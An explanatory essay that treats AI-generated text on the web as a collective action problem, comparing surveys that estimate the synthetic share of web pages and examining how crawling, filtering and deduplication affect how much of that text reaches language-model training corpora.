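# AI-generated text on the shared web as a collective action problem

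## How the web became shared training data, and why one firm's restraint does little

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it until it predicts each next word fairly well from the words before. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and the public web supplies more of the writing for it than any other source. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people have also used language models to write large amounts of text for the web, including product pages, blog posts and news items. The developers of later models collect those pages along with everything else.

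This resembles a collective action problem, in which each participant does what suits it and the group may end up with a result few members would have chosen. Model developers, publishers and individual writers all draw on the same pool of text, and many of them now add synthetic text to it. Each can stop adding it but cannot make the others stop.

Synthetic text is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote. Contamination is the unlabelled presence of synthetic text in a pool that others treat as human writing. The word does not by itself imply harm. Developers also train on synthetic text on purpose, which is not contamination because they know what the text is. In the second training stage of Olmo 3, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, more than half of the 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) come from sources that *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and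 colleagues, 2025) labels as synthetic.

People often confuse two measures of how much of the web is synthetic. The stock share is the percentage of all pages now on the web that contain synthetic text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put it at about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026. The new-page share counts only recently published pages. Suppose a web of 1,000 human pages gains 100 new ones, half of them synthetic. The new-page share is then 50% and the stock share is 4.5%. The stock share will keep rising for years even if the new-page share stays the same.

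Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and rare content when developers train successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that publishing model output at scale would "pollute" the data for later models. Whether the web meets the conditions for collapse is a separate question, since it still holds its older human-written pages.

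### From one page to a model and back

When a rabbit breeder posts advice on winter feeding on her own small site, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it reaches, may eventually fetch it. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). But crawling at scale takes money and expertise, and many training datasets start instead from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new collection of pages roughly every month for anyone to download. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawl of 7 to 20 August 2026 collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Common Crawl had not visited about a third of the addresses before.

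Whether the breeder's page gets into Common Crawl depends a good deal on links. Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when a site can be reached from other sites through fewer links. This ranking does little to select good training text. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, found that how thoroughly Common Crawl covers a site has almost no relation to how well its pages score on the programs developers use to rate and sort text after the crawl.

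The saved copy is the raw page, including menus and cookie notices, so the developer must then extract the main text. Common Crawl supplies a text version, but Penedo and colleagues, who built the open dataset FineWeb from 96 crawls, found that it kept too much of this clutter. They extracted the text from the raw pages instead, and small test models trained on the result scored better. Many pages have little main text to extract. Across 71 crawls from 2019 to 2026, Visokay and colleagues could recover at least 500 characters of it from only 58% of the captures.

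Developers also discard most of what remains before training. Those who build commercial models tend to keep their methods secret, so the fullest public accounts come from open projects. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, the last in December 2024. They removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. They then sorted these by topic, scored them for quality, cut those with low scores and repeated some of the best pages up to seven times. About one in eighty of the captured documents contributed to the final mix, 76.1% of which is Common Crawl pages.

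None of these steps tests who or what wrote the page. Two of them may favour synthetic text, though Ettinger and colleagues did not measure this. They took some of their quality classifier's examples of good writing from collections of chatbot conversations, so fluent chatbot prose should score well. They also kept only the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-identical ones. If the breeder adds a chatbot-written paragraph to a long page, the new version can replace the one she wrote alone.

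In pretraining, her text is one of a few billion documents. The model predicts each token in it, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token she used more likely in that context. Most of what the model retains of her page is a very small change in those numbers.

Some time later the owner of a pet shop asks a chatbot for 600 words on keeping rabbits in winter and posts the answer on the shop's site. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Huang and Siddarth (2023) predicted in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that copywriting tools would fill the internet with marketing text, website copy and blog posts faster than people can write them. The shop's article has no label showing that it is AI-generated. It is in English, of a sensible length and properly punctuated, so when a crawler picks it up, the filters treat it as they treated the breeder's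 page.

A private crawler does not protect a developer from this, because it visits the same web. Developers also draw on one another's datasets. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) describes AI companies as reusing the same basic training sets, derived from public data, even while they spend more and more on proprietary material. For example, *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, states that about 70% of the model's pretraining corpus came from Nemotron, a family of datasets released by the chip maker Nvidia. The newest material in the corpus dates from March 2026.

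### What kind of good is web text?

An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the one who acts. The pet-shop owner gets an article, while any trouble it causes, however slight, falls on people who later collect web text. Free-riding is enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it.

Economists classify shared goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether anyone can keep others from using them (excludability). Under the scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, fish stocks are a common-pool resource because they are rivalrous and it is hard to keep people from fishing them. National defence is a public good because it protects everyone in the country, and protecting one resident takes nothing from another.

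Writers on the web have usually compared it to a shared resource such as a fishery. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, treated information as a common-pool resource two decades before ChatGPT. Huang and Siddarth describe the digital commons in the same way, as something that individuals can free-ride on or poison, with great collective harm. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) credits the writer Erik Hoel with calling AI pollution a "tragedy of the commons".

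The label fits badly in one respect, because a developer who downloads the rabbit page leaves it available for everyone else. Huang and Siddarth themselves describe digital goods as non-rivalrous. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the analogy with traditional commons but insists that knowledge commons are also fundamentally different.

Both descriptions can hold once it is clear which good is at stake. Synthetic text does not use up human pages. Every page that was on the web in 2021 is still there unless someone has deleted or changed it. But a developer who draws pages at random now gets fewer human ones per thousand and has to spend more to separate them from synthetic ones. Before 2022, anyone could take a web page for human writing with little checking. Machine-made spam and machine translation existed, but not much machine-made text read as if a person had written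 it. Nobody paid for that convenience, and one collector's use of it did not reduce another's. It was a public good, and unlabelled synthetic text degrades it much as smoke degrades clean air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases where people must contribute resources from cases where they must restrain themselves, and it gives limiting pollution as an example of restraint. Limiting contamination of the web belongs in the same category.

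Crawling does bring back some rivalry, because a crawl has room for only a couple of billion pages, and fetching a synthetic page can mean leaving a human-written one for another month. Ostendorff estimates that in each crawl examined, Common Crawl did not fetch tens of millions of high-quality pages whose addresses it knew. Ostendorff did not test whether synthetic pages had crowded them out.

The comparison with smoke is also limited, because a factory owner can live upwind, whereas a firm that sells a language model usually has to train the next one on the same web. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) treats contamination as a problem for AI developers as well as for supporters of the commons. Each firm therefore has some reason to care about the state of the web, but no reason to count the harm its own output does to everybody else's training.

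### Holding back as a producer, holding back as a trainer

A model developer usually both produces synthetic text, through its customers, and collects text from the web to train its models. It can abstain from either, with quite different effects.

As a producer, a firm can stop adding unlabelled synthetic text to the web. It might refuse bulk article-writing jobs, for instance, or mark its output so that others can recognise it. Everyone who collects web text afterwards then gets slightly cleaner data, including competitors that changed nothing. The firm loses customers or takes on the work of marking, but gets only a small part of the benefit. Its competitors do best when it restrains itself and they carry on. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, give a formal model of a related problem, in which people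 who each sensibly delegate work to AI can all end up worse off.

As a trainer, the firm can refuse to ingest synthetic text. This leaves the web unchanged, so nobody else gains. The firm itself gains only if the text would have hurt its model and if it can tell which text to refuse, which is difficult. Visokay and colleagues stress that detectors, programs that estimate from the text alone whether a language model wrote it, miss some synthetic pages and flag some human ones. A strict filter therefore discards human writing, perhaps the odd or formulaic kind more than the rest, and a lenient one lets synthetic text through. A trainer that filtered well and published its corpus would help others too, since developers reuse released datasets, but it would be giving competitors the benefit of its work.

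A firm training a model can easily and reliably exclude text labelled as AI-generated, but it depends on the producers of that text, most of them its competitors, to label it. Shumailov and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone could track generated content at scale, and proposed that the parties who create and deploy language models share the information needed to determine where a text came from.

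### How far one producer can move the share

In a hypothetical web of 100 pages, 25 are synthetic, and one firm's tools wrote a tenth of those, or 2.5 pages. If the firm stops and nothing replaces its output, 22.5 of the remaining 97.5 pages are synthetic, so the synthetic share falls only from 25% to 23.1%.

The firm's users still want their articles, though. If four fifths of them switch to a rival tool, they still publish 2 of the 2.5 pages. That makes 24.5 synthetic pages among 99.5, or 24.6%. The firm has given up this whole line of business and lowered the share by about 0.4 percentage points.

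If *s* is the original synthetic share, *f* is the firm's part of it and *r* is the fraction of the firm's output that rivals replace, the new share is *s*(1 − *k*)/(1 − *sk*), where *k* = *f*(1 − *r*). For a given *s*, the firm's effect depends only on *k*, so even a firm with a large market share can have little effect when substitutes are easy to find. If a firm's tools wrote half of the synthetic pages and its users switched at the same four-fifths rate, *k* would be 0.1 and the share would fall to 23.1%, the same result the small firm achieved when nobody switched.

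The four-fifths figure is an assumption, and the result is sensitive both to it and to what the remaining users do. If all of the firm's users went back to writing for themselves, human pages would replace the 2.5 synthetic ones and the synthetic share would be 22.5%. If users do not move to a tool that omits the label, labelling has the same effect as stopping for any trainer that discards labelled pages. Such a trainer would be left with 22.5 unlabelled synthetic pages among 97.5.

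The example overstates the effect of restraint because it treats the firm's pages as gone. Pages already published mostly stay up, so a firm that stops today immediately changes the synthetic share of new pages but only slows the rise in the synthetic share of all pages online. A larger coalition also achieves little while one tool remains open to everybody. If ten firms each account for a tenth of the synthetic pages, nine of them stop, and four fifths of their users move to the remaining firm, the synthetic share falls from 25% to 21.5%.

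## Surveys of the web with AI detectors

The examples above started from a synthetic share of 25%, close to the largest web survey's estimate for August 2026. Estimates from other surveys in 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 74%. All of them ran web text through detectors and counted what the detectors flagged, but they sampled different parts of the web and set different thresholds for how much machine writing makes a page synthetic.

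Two of the surveys estimate the stock share. Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl collections. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 collections. Other surveys focus on new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used pages that the Internet Archive had captured for the first time. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites instead of single pages.

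The remaining two surveys come from marketing firms that help companies get found in search engines. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers articles, and Ahrefs' *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (2025) covers new pages of any kind. Ahrefs used a detector that it was about to launch as a product.

A detector gives each text a score, and the researcher chooses the score above which a text counts as synthetic. Most of these surveys used some version of Pangram, a detector trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Its maker sells some versions and has released a free one, Open Pangram. Binoculars, another detector, needs no labelled examples. It uses two related language models to measure how predictable a text is, and flags text more predictable than human writing usually is.

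| Survey | Sample | Detector | What counts as synthetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, all languages, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars on pages with English | A page with generated or AI-edited text, after correction for detector error | 23.6% of pages in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | A page scoring at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 10% of all pages in July 2026; 35% of those with a date after ChatGPT's release |
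| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per host, target of 10,000 a month, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram 3 | A page whose longest paragraph is generated or AI-assisted | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 English sites, 15 pages from each, 2020 to July 2026 | Binoculars | A site whose prose is mostly generated | 20.9% in early 2026 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles published January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | An article that is mostly generated or AI-assisted | 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026 |
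| Ahrefs | 900,000 English pages new in April 2025, one per domain | Its own | A page with any AI text | 74.2% |

### What each survey counted

Pew's two figures come from the same crawl and the same detector, and differ only in whether they count all pages or only new ones. They are consistent if a little over a quarter of the pages in the July 2026 crawl date from after ChatGPT's release and the detector wrongly flags about 1% of the older pages. That calculation assumes that pages with a publication date are typical, but only 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl have one in their code, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

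The surveys also define "new" differently. Graphite used the publication date on the page. Ahrefs counted a page as new when its crawler first found it, and Dolezal and colleagues did so when the Internet Archive first saved it. A crawler may take years to reach a page, so some pages counted as new are older, which lowers the synthetic share. Dolezal and colleagues also describe their sample as newly published websites, although a new page on an old site could qualify.

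The 20.9% from He and Govindan applies to sites that first appeared in early 2026, of which their sample has only 2,839. Among all 117,069 sites, the share is 7.3%. They date each site by its earliest archived page in the sample, as a stand-in for when it was created. Their abstract describes the 20.9% as a share of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, which could be misread as including older sites.

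The surveys by Ahrefs and by Dolezal and colleagues took one page from each site, which gives small sites heavy weight. In the data of Visokay and colleagues, the least-linked sites make up 90% of domains but only about two fifths of pages, and synthetic text is most common on them. Sampling one page per site will therefore find a higher share of synthetic text than sampling pages at random.

Counting whole sites can hide how much machine-written text they hold. He and Govindan describe a group of 18 recipe and lifestyle sites that together hold more than 290,000 machine-written posts but add only 18 to a count of sites. The method also leaves out most small sites, because it needs 15 pages of reasonably long English prose from each. Only 9% of the sites in the original sample had that many.

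The largest differences come from how each survey classifies text that a person and a language model produced together. Ahrefs found some AI text on 74.2% of new pages, but classified only 2.5% of pages as purely AI-written and 71.7% as mixed. The percentages in its breakdown of the mixed pages could refer to all pages or only to the mixed ones. Depending on which is right, AI text made up more than 40% of the content on between 28% and 39% of pages. That is close to the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found at about the same time, so the two surveys' findings may differ less than their headline figures suggest.

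At the other extreme, He and Govindan wanted their classifier to treat human-written pages as human even after language models had rewritten them, whereas Visokay and colleagues would count such pages as synthetic. He and Govindan built 328 test sites from these rewrites, and the classifier labeled all but one to three of them as human in each trial.

None of the surveys provides much evidence about short posts or social media. Crawlers cannot reach pages behind logins, and many platforms block them. Detectors are also unreliable on very short passages, so Visokay and colleagues restrict their estimate to pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

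### Correcting for detector error

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the share of synthetic texts it correctly flags. If both rates are known, the true share follows from the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If 300 of 1,000 English pages are synthetic, a detector with a sensitivity of 72% and a false positive rate of 4.5% flags, on average, 216 of the synthetic pages and 31.5 of the 700 human ones, or 24.75% of all pages. The formula then gives the correct synthetic share, (24.75 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5) = 30%. These rates are realistic. Visokay and colleagues measured both for Open Pangram, the sensitivity on a benchmark of texts from many models and the false positive rate on English web pages from before 2022.

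The estimate of the true share is only as accurate as the sensitivity used to calculate it. Open Pangram flagged 94% of essays that people had written together with a language model. At that sensitivity, a flagged share of 24.75% would mean a true share of 22.6%.

The formula corrects a total but cannot be used to identify which flags are wrong, and many flags will be wrong when synthetic text is rare. He and Govindan give an example in which 5% of sites are synthetic and the detector catches all of them but has a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 sites, it flags the 500 synthetic ones and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about one flag in six is wrong.

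This is why they judge a site by 15 pages. They run Binoculars on each page and feed the spread of the scores to a small classifier. In tests on sites of known origin, judging by a single page gave false positive rates of up to about 0.7% and missed up to about 15% of synthetic sites. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. The classifier still wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible, probably because that text appears so often in training data that it is highly predictable to language models.

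Error rates also vary by type of page. At the cut-off Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 but 28.5% of bilingual ones. The researchers assumed that practically all flags on pages this old were false, since the pages predate ChatGPT. To correct for these errors, they used 30 crawls from before 2022 to estimate separate false positive rates by language, page length, domain type and position in the link network.

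That assumption looks safe. Pangram 4, a commercial version, flagged two of the 20,100 old pages it was run on, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody knows which recent pages are synthetic, so Visokay and colleagues had to estimate it from collections of labelled text. On English collections not used in its training, Open Pangram detected between 66% and 100% of the texts with AI involvement. In other languages it detected only 36%, and the machine-written texts in that test came from models of around 2023. Because newer models now write many of the pages and the mix of text on the web has changed, Visokay and colleagues also allow both error rates to shift once after 2021 in their statistical model.

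The final estimate depends heavily on that single shift in the false positive rate. Without it, the August 2026 figure is 27.7%, but the model fits the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the rate drift gradually instead, the series ended anywhere between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift was allowed. A rise in flags can mean more synthetic pages or more false flags on human pages, and the recent data alone cannot distinguish the two. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% assumes the single shift, so the real uncertainty is considerably wider.

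The second detector, Binoculars, added very little. In benchmarks it catches between about a third and three quarters of texts with AI involvement, but on the recent web it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The 24% estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

Binoculars may do so badly because detectors can miss the output of newer models, as He and Govindan found with their own classifier. It caught nearly all of the 45 sites they generated in April 2025 with the AI tool of Wix, a website-building company, but none of the 67 they generated after Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models. They therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. The share of synthetic sites in their data peaked at 25.0% among sites first archived in the first half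 of 2025 and then dipped, and they suspect that the classifier was missing the output of newer models.

Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 test pages, half of them from the new Wix sites. But using it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

Correction matters much less for Graphite, because such low error rates move its result of 49.9% by less than half a percentage point. The firm measured false positive rates below 2% for all three of its detectors, using 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. It also had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed fewer than 2% of these on average. However, Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had edited. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports that an earlier Graphite study used a single detector, Surfer,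 with a false positive rate of 4.2%. Its estimates were 3.3 points higher on average.

Dolezal and colleagues did not correct their figure. They chose Pangram 3 after it made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words in their own tests, but those tests used only 20 human and 20 synthetic texts for each range of lengths. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts would have a better than one-in-three chance of flagging none of 20.

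Four of the six surveys used Pangram in some form. If its detectors all miss the same kinds of AI text, or all mistake the same kinds of human writing for a chatbot's, the four surveys will err in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Pangram gave free use of its products to Dolezal and colleagues and to Visokay and colleagues. Both teams state that the company had no say in their research.

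### Why two surveys with the same detector disagree

Visokay and colleagues put the synthetic share of pages at 32.8% for English-only pages in August 2026, while Bestvater and colleagues put it at 10% for English-language pages a month earlier. Both teams ran Open Pangram on pages sampled from Common Crawl, so neither the source of the pages nor the detector can explain the threefold difference.

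Much of the gap comes from which pages the surveys counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters, such as login screens and pages that are mostly navigation, and kept about 58% of captures. If they kept the same proportion of English pages, and none of the excluded pages has synthetic text, then 32.8% of eligible English pages is equivalent to about 19% of all English pages.

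The teams also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page, while Bestvater and colleagues used Common Crawl's text version, which includes menus and notices. A machine-written product description may score lower if the text also includes a long list of links.

Visokay and colleagues try to reconcile the two results in an appendix. They calculate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures if nobody extracted the main text first. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's figure of 10%, but that figure is below the range, which leaves a difference of 3 to 9 percentage points unexplained.

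Some of that probably comes from the cut-off and the lack of correction. Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the other survey, so their procedure was stricter. A stricter procedure also misses more synthetic pages, and they did not adjust for this. They chose their cut-off to match the totals from Pangram 3.3, a commercial version. The two versions agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages, but most of that agreement was on pages that neither flagged, because the sample had so few synthetic pages. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

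The definition of an English page may matter too. The 32.8% figure covers only pages where Common Crawl detected English and no other language. If the Pew sample includes bilingual pages, which have a lower synthetic share, the comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues is about 28%. Allowing for the excluded pages lowers that to about 16%.

Each of these causes would help explain the difference between the two figures, but neither survey reports enough to show how much each contributes or whether together they account for all of it. Running both procedures on the same pages would settle this. The higher figure is probably more useful to someone collecting training data, since developers also extract the main text and discard pages with little of it. The 10% figure is a better guide to what a crawler collects before any processing, though it is likely to be somewhat low even for that.

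### Where synthetic text is most common

Commercial sites have far more AI-generated text than institutional ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com domains were AI-generated in August 2026, compared with 20.4% on .net, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. The figures from Bestvater and colleagues for 2026 are much lower but in nearly the same order, at about 9% for .com, 4.6% for .org and around 1% for both .edu and .gov.

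Part of the difference between domains comes from other differences between their pages. Pages on .com domains, for example, are more often in English. When Visokay and colleagues gave every type of domain the same mix of languages, page lengths and link positions, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. The adjusted .gov figure is less certain, because many combinations of language, length and link position in that mix are rare on government sites.

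Language makes almost as large a difference. Pages without English had a synthetic share of 17.0%, about half that of English-only pages, and bilingual pages had a share of 20.2%. English-only pages were only 0.6 points ahead of pages without English in February 2023, but the gap had grown to 15.8 points by August 2026. The gap's existence is more certain than its size, because Open Pangram is weak outside English and different versions of the statistical model put the share for pages without English anywhere from 13.3% to 18.4%. That category also combines languages as different as Japanese and Spanish, so its share is a poor guide to any one of them.

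Visokay and colleagues also sorted domains by PageRank, a score that is high when many important domains link to a site. The most central tier contains a few hundred domains, such as WordPress.org, Harvard and the European Union, and 11.6% of its pages were synthetic. The share was 27.5% in the least central tier, which consists mainly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It rose with each step from the most central tier to the least, and adjusting for language, length and domain type barely changed the pattern.

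The two least central tiers of the link network account for 78.8% of the growth in synthetic text since December 2021, somewhat more than their 70.5% share of pages. Synthetic text has spread to every part of the network, but faster in these tiers, where its share rose by about 24 percentage points, compared with 16 in the rest of the web.

Synthetic text also appears to be more common on longer pages, at an estimated 30.2% for pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% for those with fewer than 150. Some of this difference may come from the detector. Detectors tend to miss more synthetic text in short passages, but the statistical model uses the same sensitivity for every length, so its estimate for short pages is probably too low.

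Established sites also publish synthetic text. A study by He and Govindan covered 34,172 sites that had pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages scored as clearly more machine-like than the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates, the same test flagged only about 1% of sites. One employee-benefits site kept the same author name and topics, but its posts became shorter and more formulaic.

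AI-generated text also reaches people through search engines. In 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing with 10,000 how-to questions. For 43.8% of them, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly AI-generated site. These sites ranked almost as well as others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

The content of the pages also matters for training, because model collapse involves the loss of rare content. Dolezal and colleagues found that synthetic pages were closer to each other in meaning than human-written pages were, with an average similarity score 33% higher. They also hired people to check factual claims from the pages and found no significant link between a month's synthetic share and its rate of false claims. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a modest effect.

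### Whether growth has levelled off

According to Graphite, 35.9% of new articles were mostly AI-generated a year after ChatGPT's release, and 48% were after two years. The share has stayed within about a percentage point of 50% in every quarter since the start of 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reported this as a sign that the rise in AI writing had levelled off.

The stock share shows no such pause. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. The stock share can keep rising while the new-page share is flat, but if new pages arrive at a steady rate and half of them are synthetic, its growth should slow as it approaches 50% rather than nearly double.

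Several explanations could reconcile the two results. Graphite looked only at English pages whose code identifies them as articles, so the share of synthetic text may still be growing on shop pages, company sites and pages in other languages. Common Crawl may be collecting a larger proportion of recent pages than it used to, or site owners may be rewriting old ones. Some of the acceleration could also come from detector error, since Visokay and colleagues cannot fully separate a late rise in synthetic pages from a late rise in false positives. Pew's uncorrected counts from the same detector also rose quickly in 2026, reaching 9.4% on .com domains, up from 6.6% in the second half of 2025.

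Graphite suggests that publishers stopped increasing their output of AI articles because such articles do badly in search. Axios reports that the firm's earlier work found that people had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search. The Bing results fit this explanation less well, because synthetic sites ranked nearly as high there as other sites. But the search engines, queries and definitions all differ, and a site's ranking can vary widely between engines.

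### The forecast of 90% by 2026

AI's share of online text is well below 90% in all the surveys. A widely repeated forecast, which Axios traces to a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, held that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. By the most careful estimate, AI's share of existing web text was about 24% in August 2026. Among new pages and articles, the share ranges from roughly a third to a half. Ahrefs' figure is higher, at 74.2%, but it includes pages with only a trace of AI text.

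A 90% share of the stock was never plausible for text unless most old pages disappeared. Even if language models had written every page since 2022, new pages would have to outnumber the surviving old ones by nine to one for the share to reach 90%. The forecast covered online content in general, including images and video, while the surveys measured only text on pages that a crawler can reach. The surveys cannot rule out a much higher share on video or social platforms, but they show that the forecast was badly wrong about the part of the web that supplies most training text.

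## What reaches training corpora, and how models trained on recent crawls perform

Developers use only a small part of what crawlers collect. Olmo 3's developers, for example, used about one in eighty of the documents they started with. A crawl that is 24% synthetic could therefore yield a corpus with almost no synthetic text or one that is more than 24% synthetic, depending on how often synthetic pages pass the filters compared with human ones.

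*FineWeb*, a 2024 web report from Hugging Face, describes in unusual detail how its team chose these filters for the dataset of the same name. A first round of filtering left about 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. Removing duplicates within each crawl cut this to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to 15 trillion.

### Whether the filters remove synthetic text

Selecting by language and length probably raises the synthetic share of an English corpus. By the estimates of Visokay and colleagues, keeping only English raises the share from about a quarter to about a third. Setting a minimum length would also raise it, because this mostly removes login screens and menus, which contain little text of any kind.

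The rules about form are meant to catch badly made pages. To find useful ones, the FineWeb team computed more than fifty statistics, such as average line length, on a better and a worse dataset. They picked the statistics that differed most between the two, chose cut-offs, and trained small models to see whether each cut-off helped. They kept three of seventeen candidate rules. One removes pages on which very few lines end in punctuation, because these were mostly short lists or fragments of page layout such as "Home" and "Sign up". Chatbot prose easily passes a rule like this because most of its lines end in punctuation.

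Such rules also don't check whether a text is correct. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran computer-generated code with deliberate errors through a public pipeline for cleaning code. Faults such as invented facts or broken logic appeared in 66.5% of the samples, but 93.6% of the generated code passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from the software-sharing site GitHub. They conclude that curation keeps documents based on their format. Ordinary synthetic text, without deliberate errors, should pass at least as easily.

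Deduplication removes copies, and most synthetic text is not a copy in the relevant sense. FineWeb's method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and estimates how many of them two documents share. It computes 112 short codes for each document, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight codes match in any group. Each code matches with a probability equal to the similarity *s* of the two documents, so the chance that the method catches the pair is

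1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The chance that deduplication matches two documents is 98.8% at a similarity of 0.85, 77% at 0.75, about 5% at 0.5 and about 0.1% at 0.3. Two chatbot articles that answer the same question may make the same points in the same order and still share few five-word sequences, so deduplication can miss them. It also misses a chatbot's paraphrase of a human page, because changing every fifth word leaves no five-word sequence intact. The paraphrase then enters the corpus as a new document beside the original.

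Deduplication probably affects contamination mainly by changing the age of the pages that remain. The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all their crawls at once, working back from the newest. This deleted more than 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and hardly improved the models. In one crawl from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse for training than the nine tenths that had been removed, so the team switched to deduplicating each crawl separately.

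A page that stays online for ten years can appear in FineWeb dozens of times, once for each crawl that captured it. Pages from before ChatGPT have had the most time to accumulate copies, so pooling crawls dilutes synthetic text considerably. A rough calculation from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated suggests that a corpus with equal amounts of text from every crawl between January 2019 and August 2026 would be about 6% synthetic, a quarter of the share in the latest crawl. This assumes that the other filters leave the share unchanged. The Olmo 3 team keeps only the newest copy of each page, which tends to raise the synthetic share.

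Learned quality classifiers are the hardest filters to judge. To build FineWeb-Edu, a smaller dataset, the team had the language model Llama 3 rate about 500,000 documents from 0 to 5 for educational value at school level. They trained a small classifier to predict these ratings, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens and kept documents that scored at least 3, which removed 92% of the text. Models trained on the remainder did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but slightly worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

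A language model's preferences thus determined which twelfth of the text was kept. The classifier may favour AI-generated text, because chatbots readily produce clear explanations of school subjects. But it may also favour university and government sites, where synthetic text is rare. The team did not measure whether people or models had written the remaining documents, so either effect could be larger.

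### What filtering by authorship would cost

In 2024 the FineWeb team knew of no foolproof way to detect synthetic text, but detection has improved a great deal since. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current language models whether a person or an AI had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated ones and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts known to be human-written.

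Using models of this size on a whole crawl would be expensive. Desai and colleagues put the cost per thousand documents at $27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 for the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. At those rates, processing the 9.7 billion documents that remained after the Olmo 3 team's deduplication would cost about $260 million and $3.6 billion, respectively. These are list prices, and a developer running its own model would pay less.

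A cheaper method is also available: a large model or a commercial detector labels a sample, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the labels. The FineWeb-Edu team used this method for quality. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) used it to train ProseLens, a detector that anyone can download, on about 842,000 web documents that Pangram had labelled. On existing benchmarks, ProseLens caught 98.9% of fully AI-generated documents, with a false positive rate of 0.7%.

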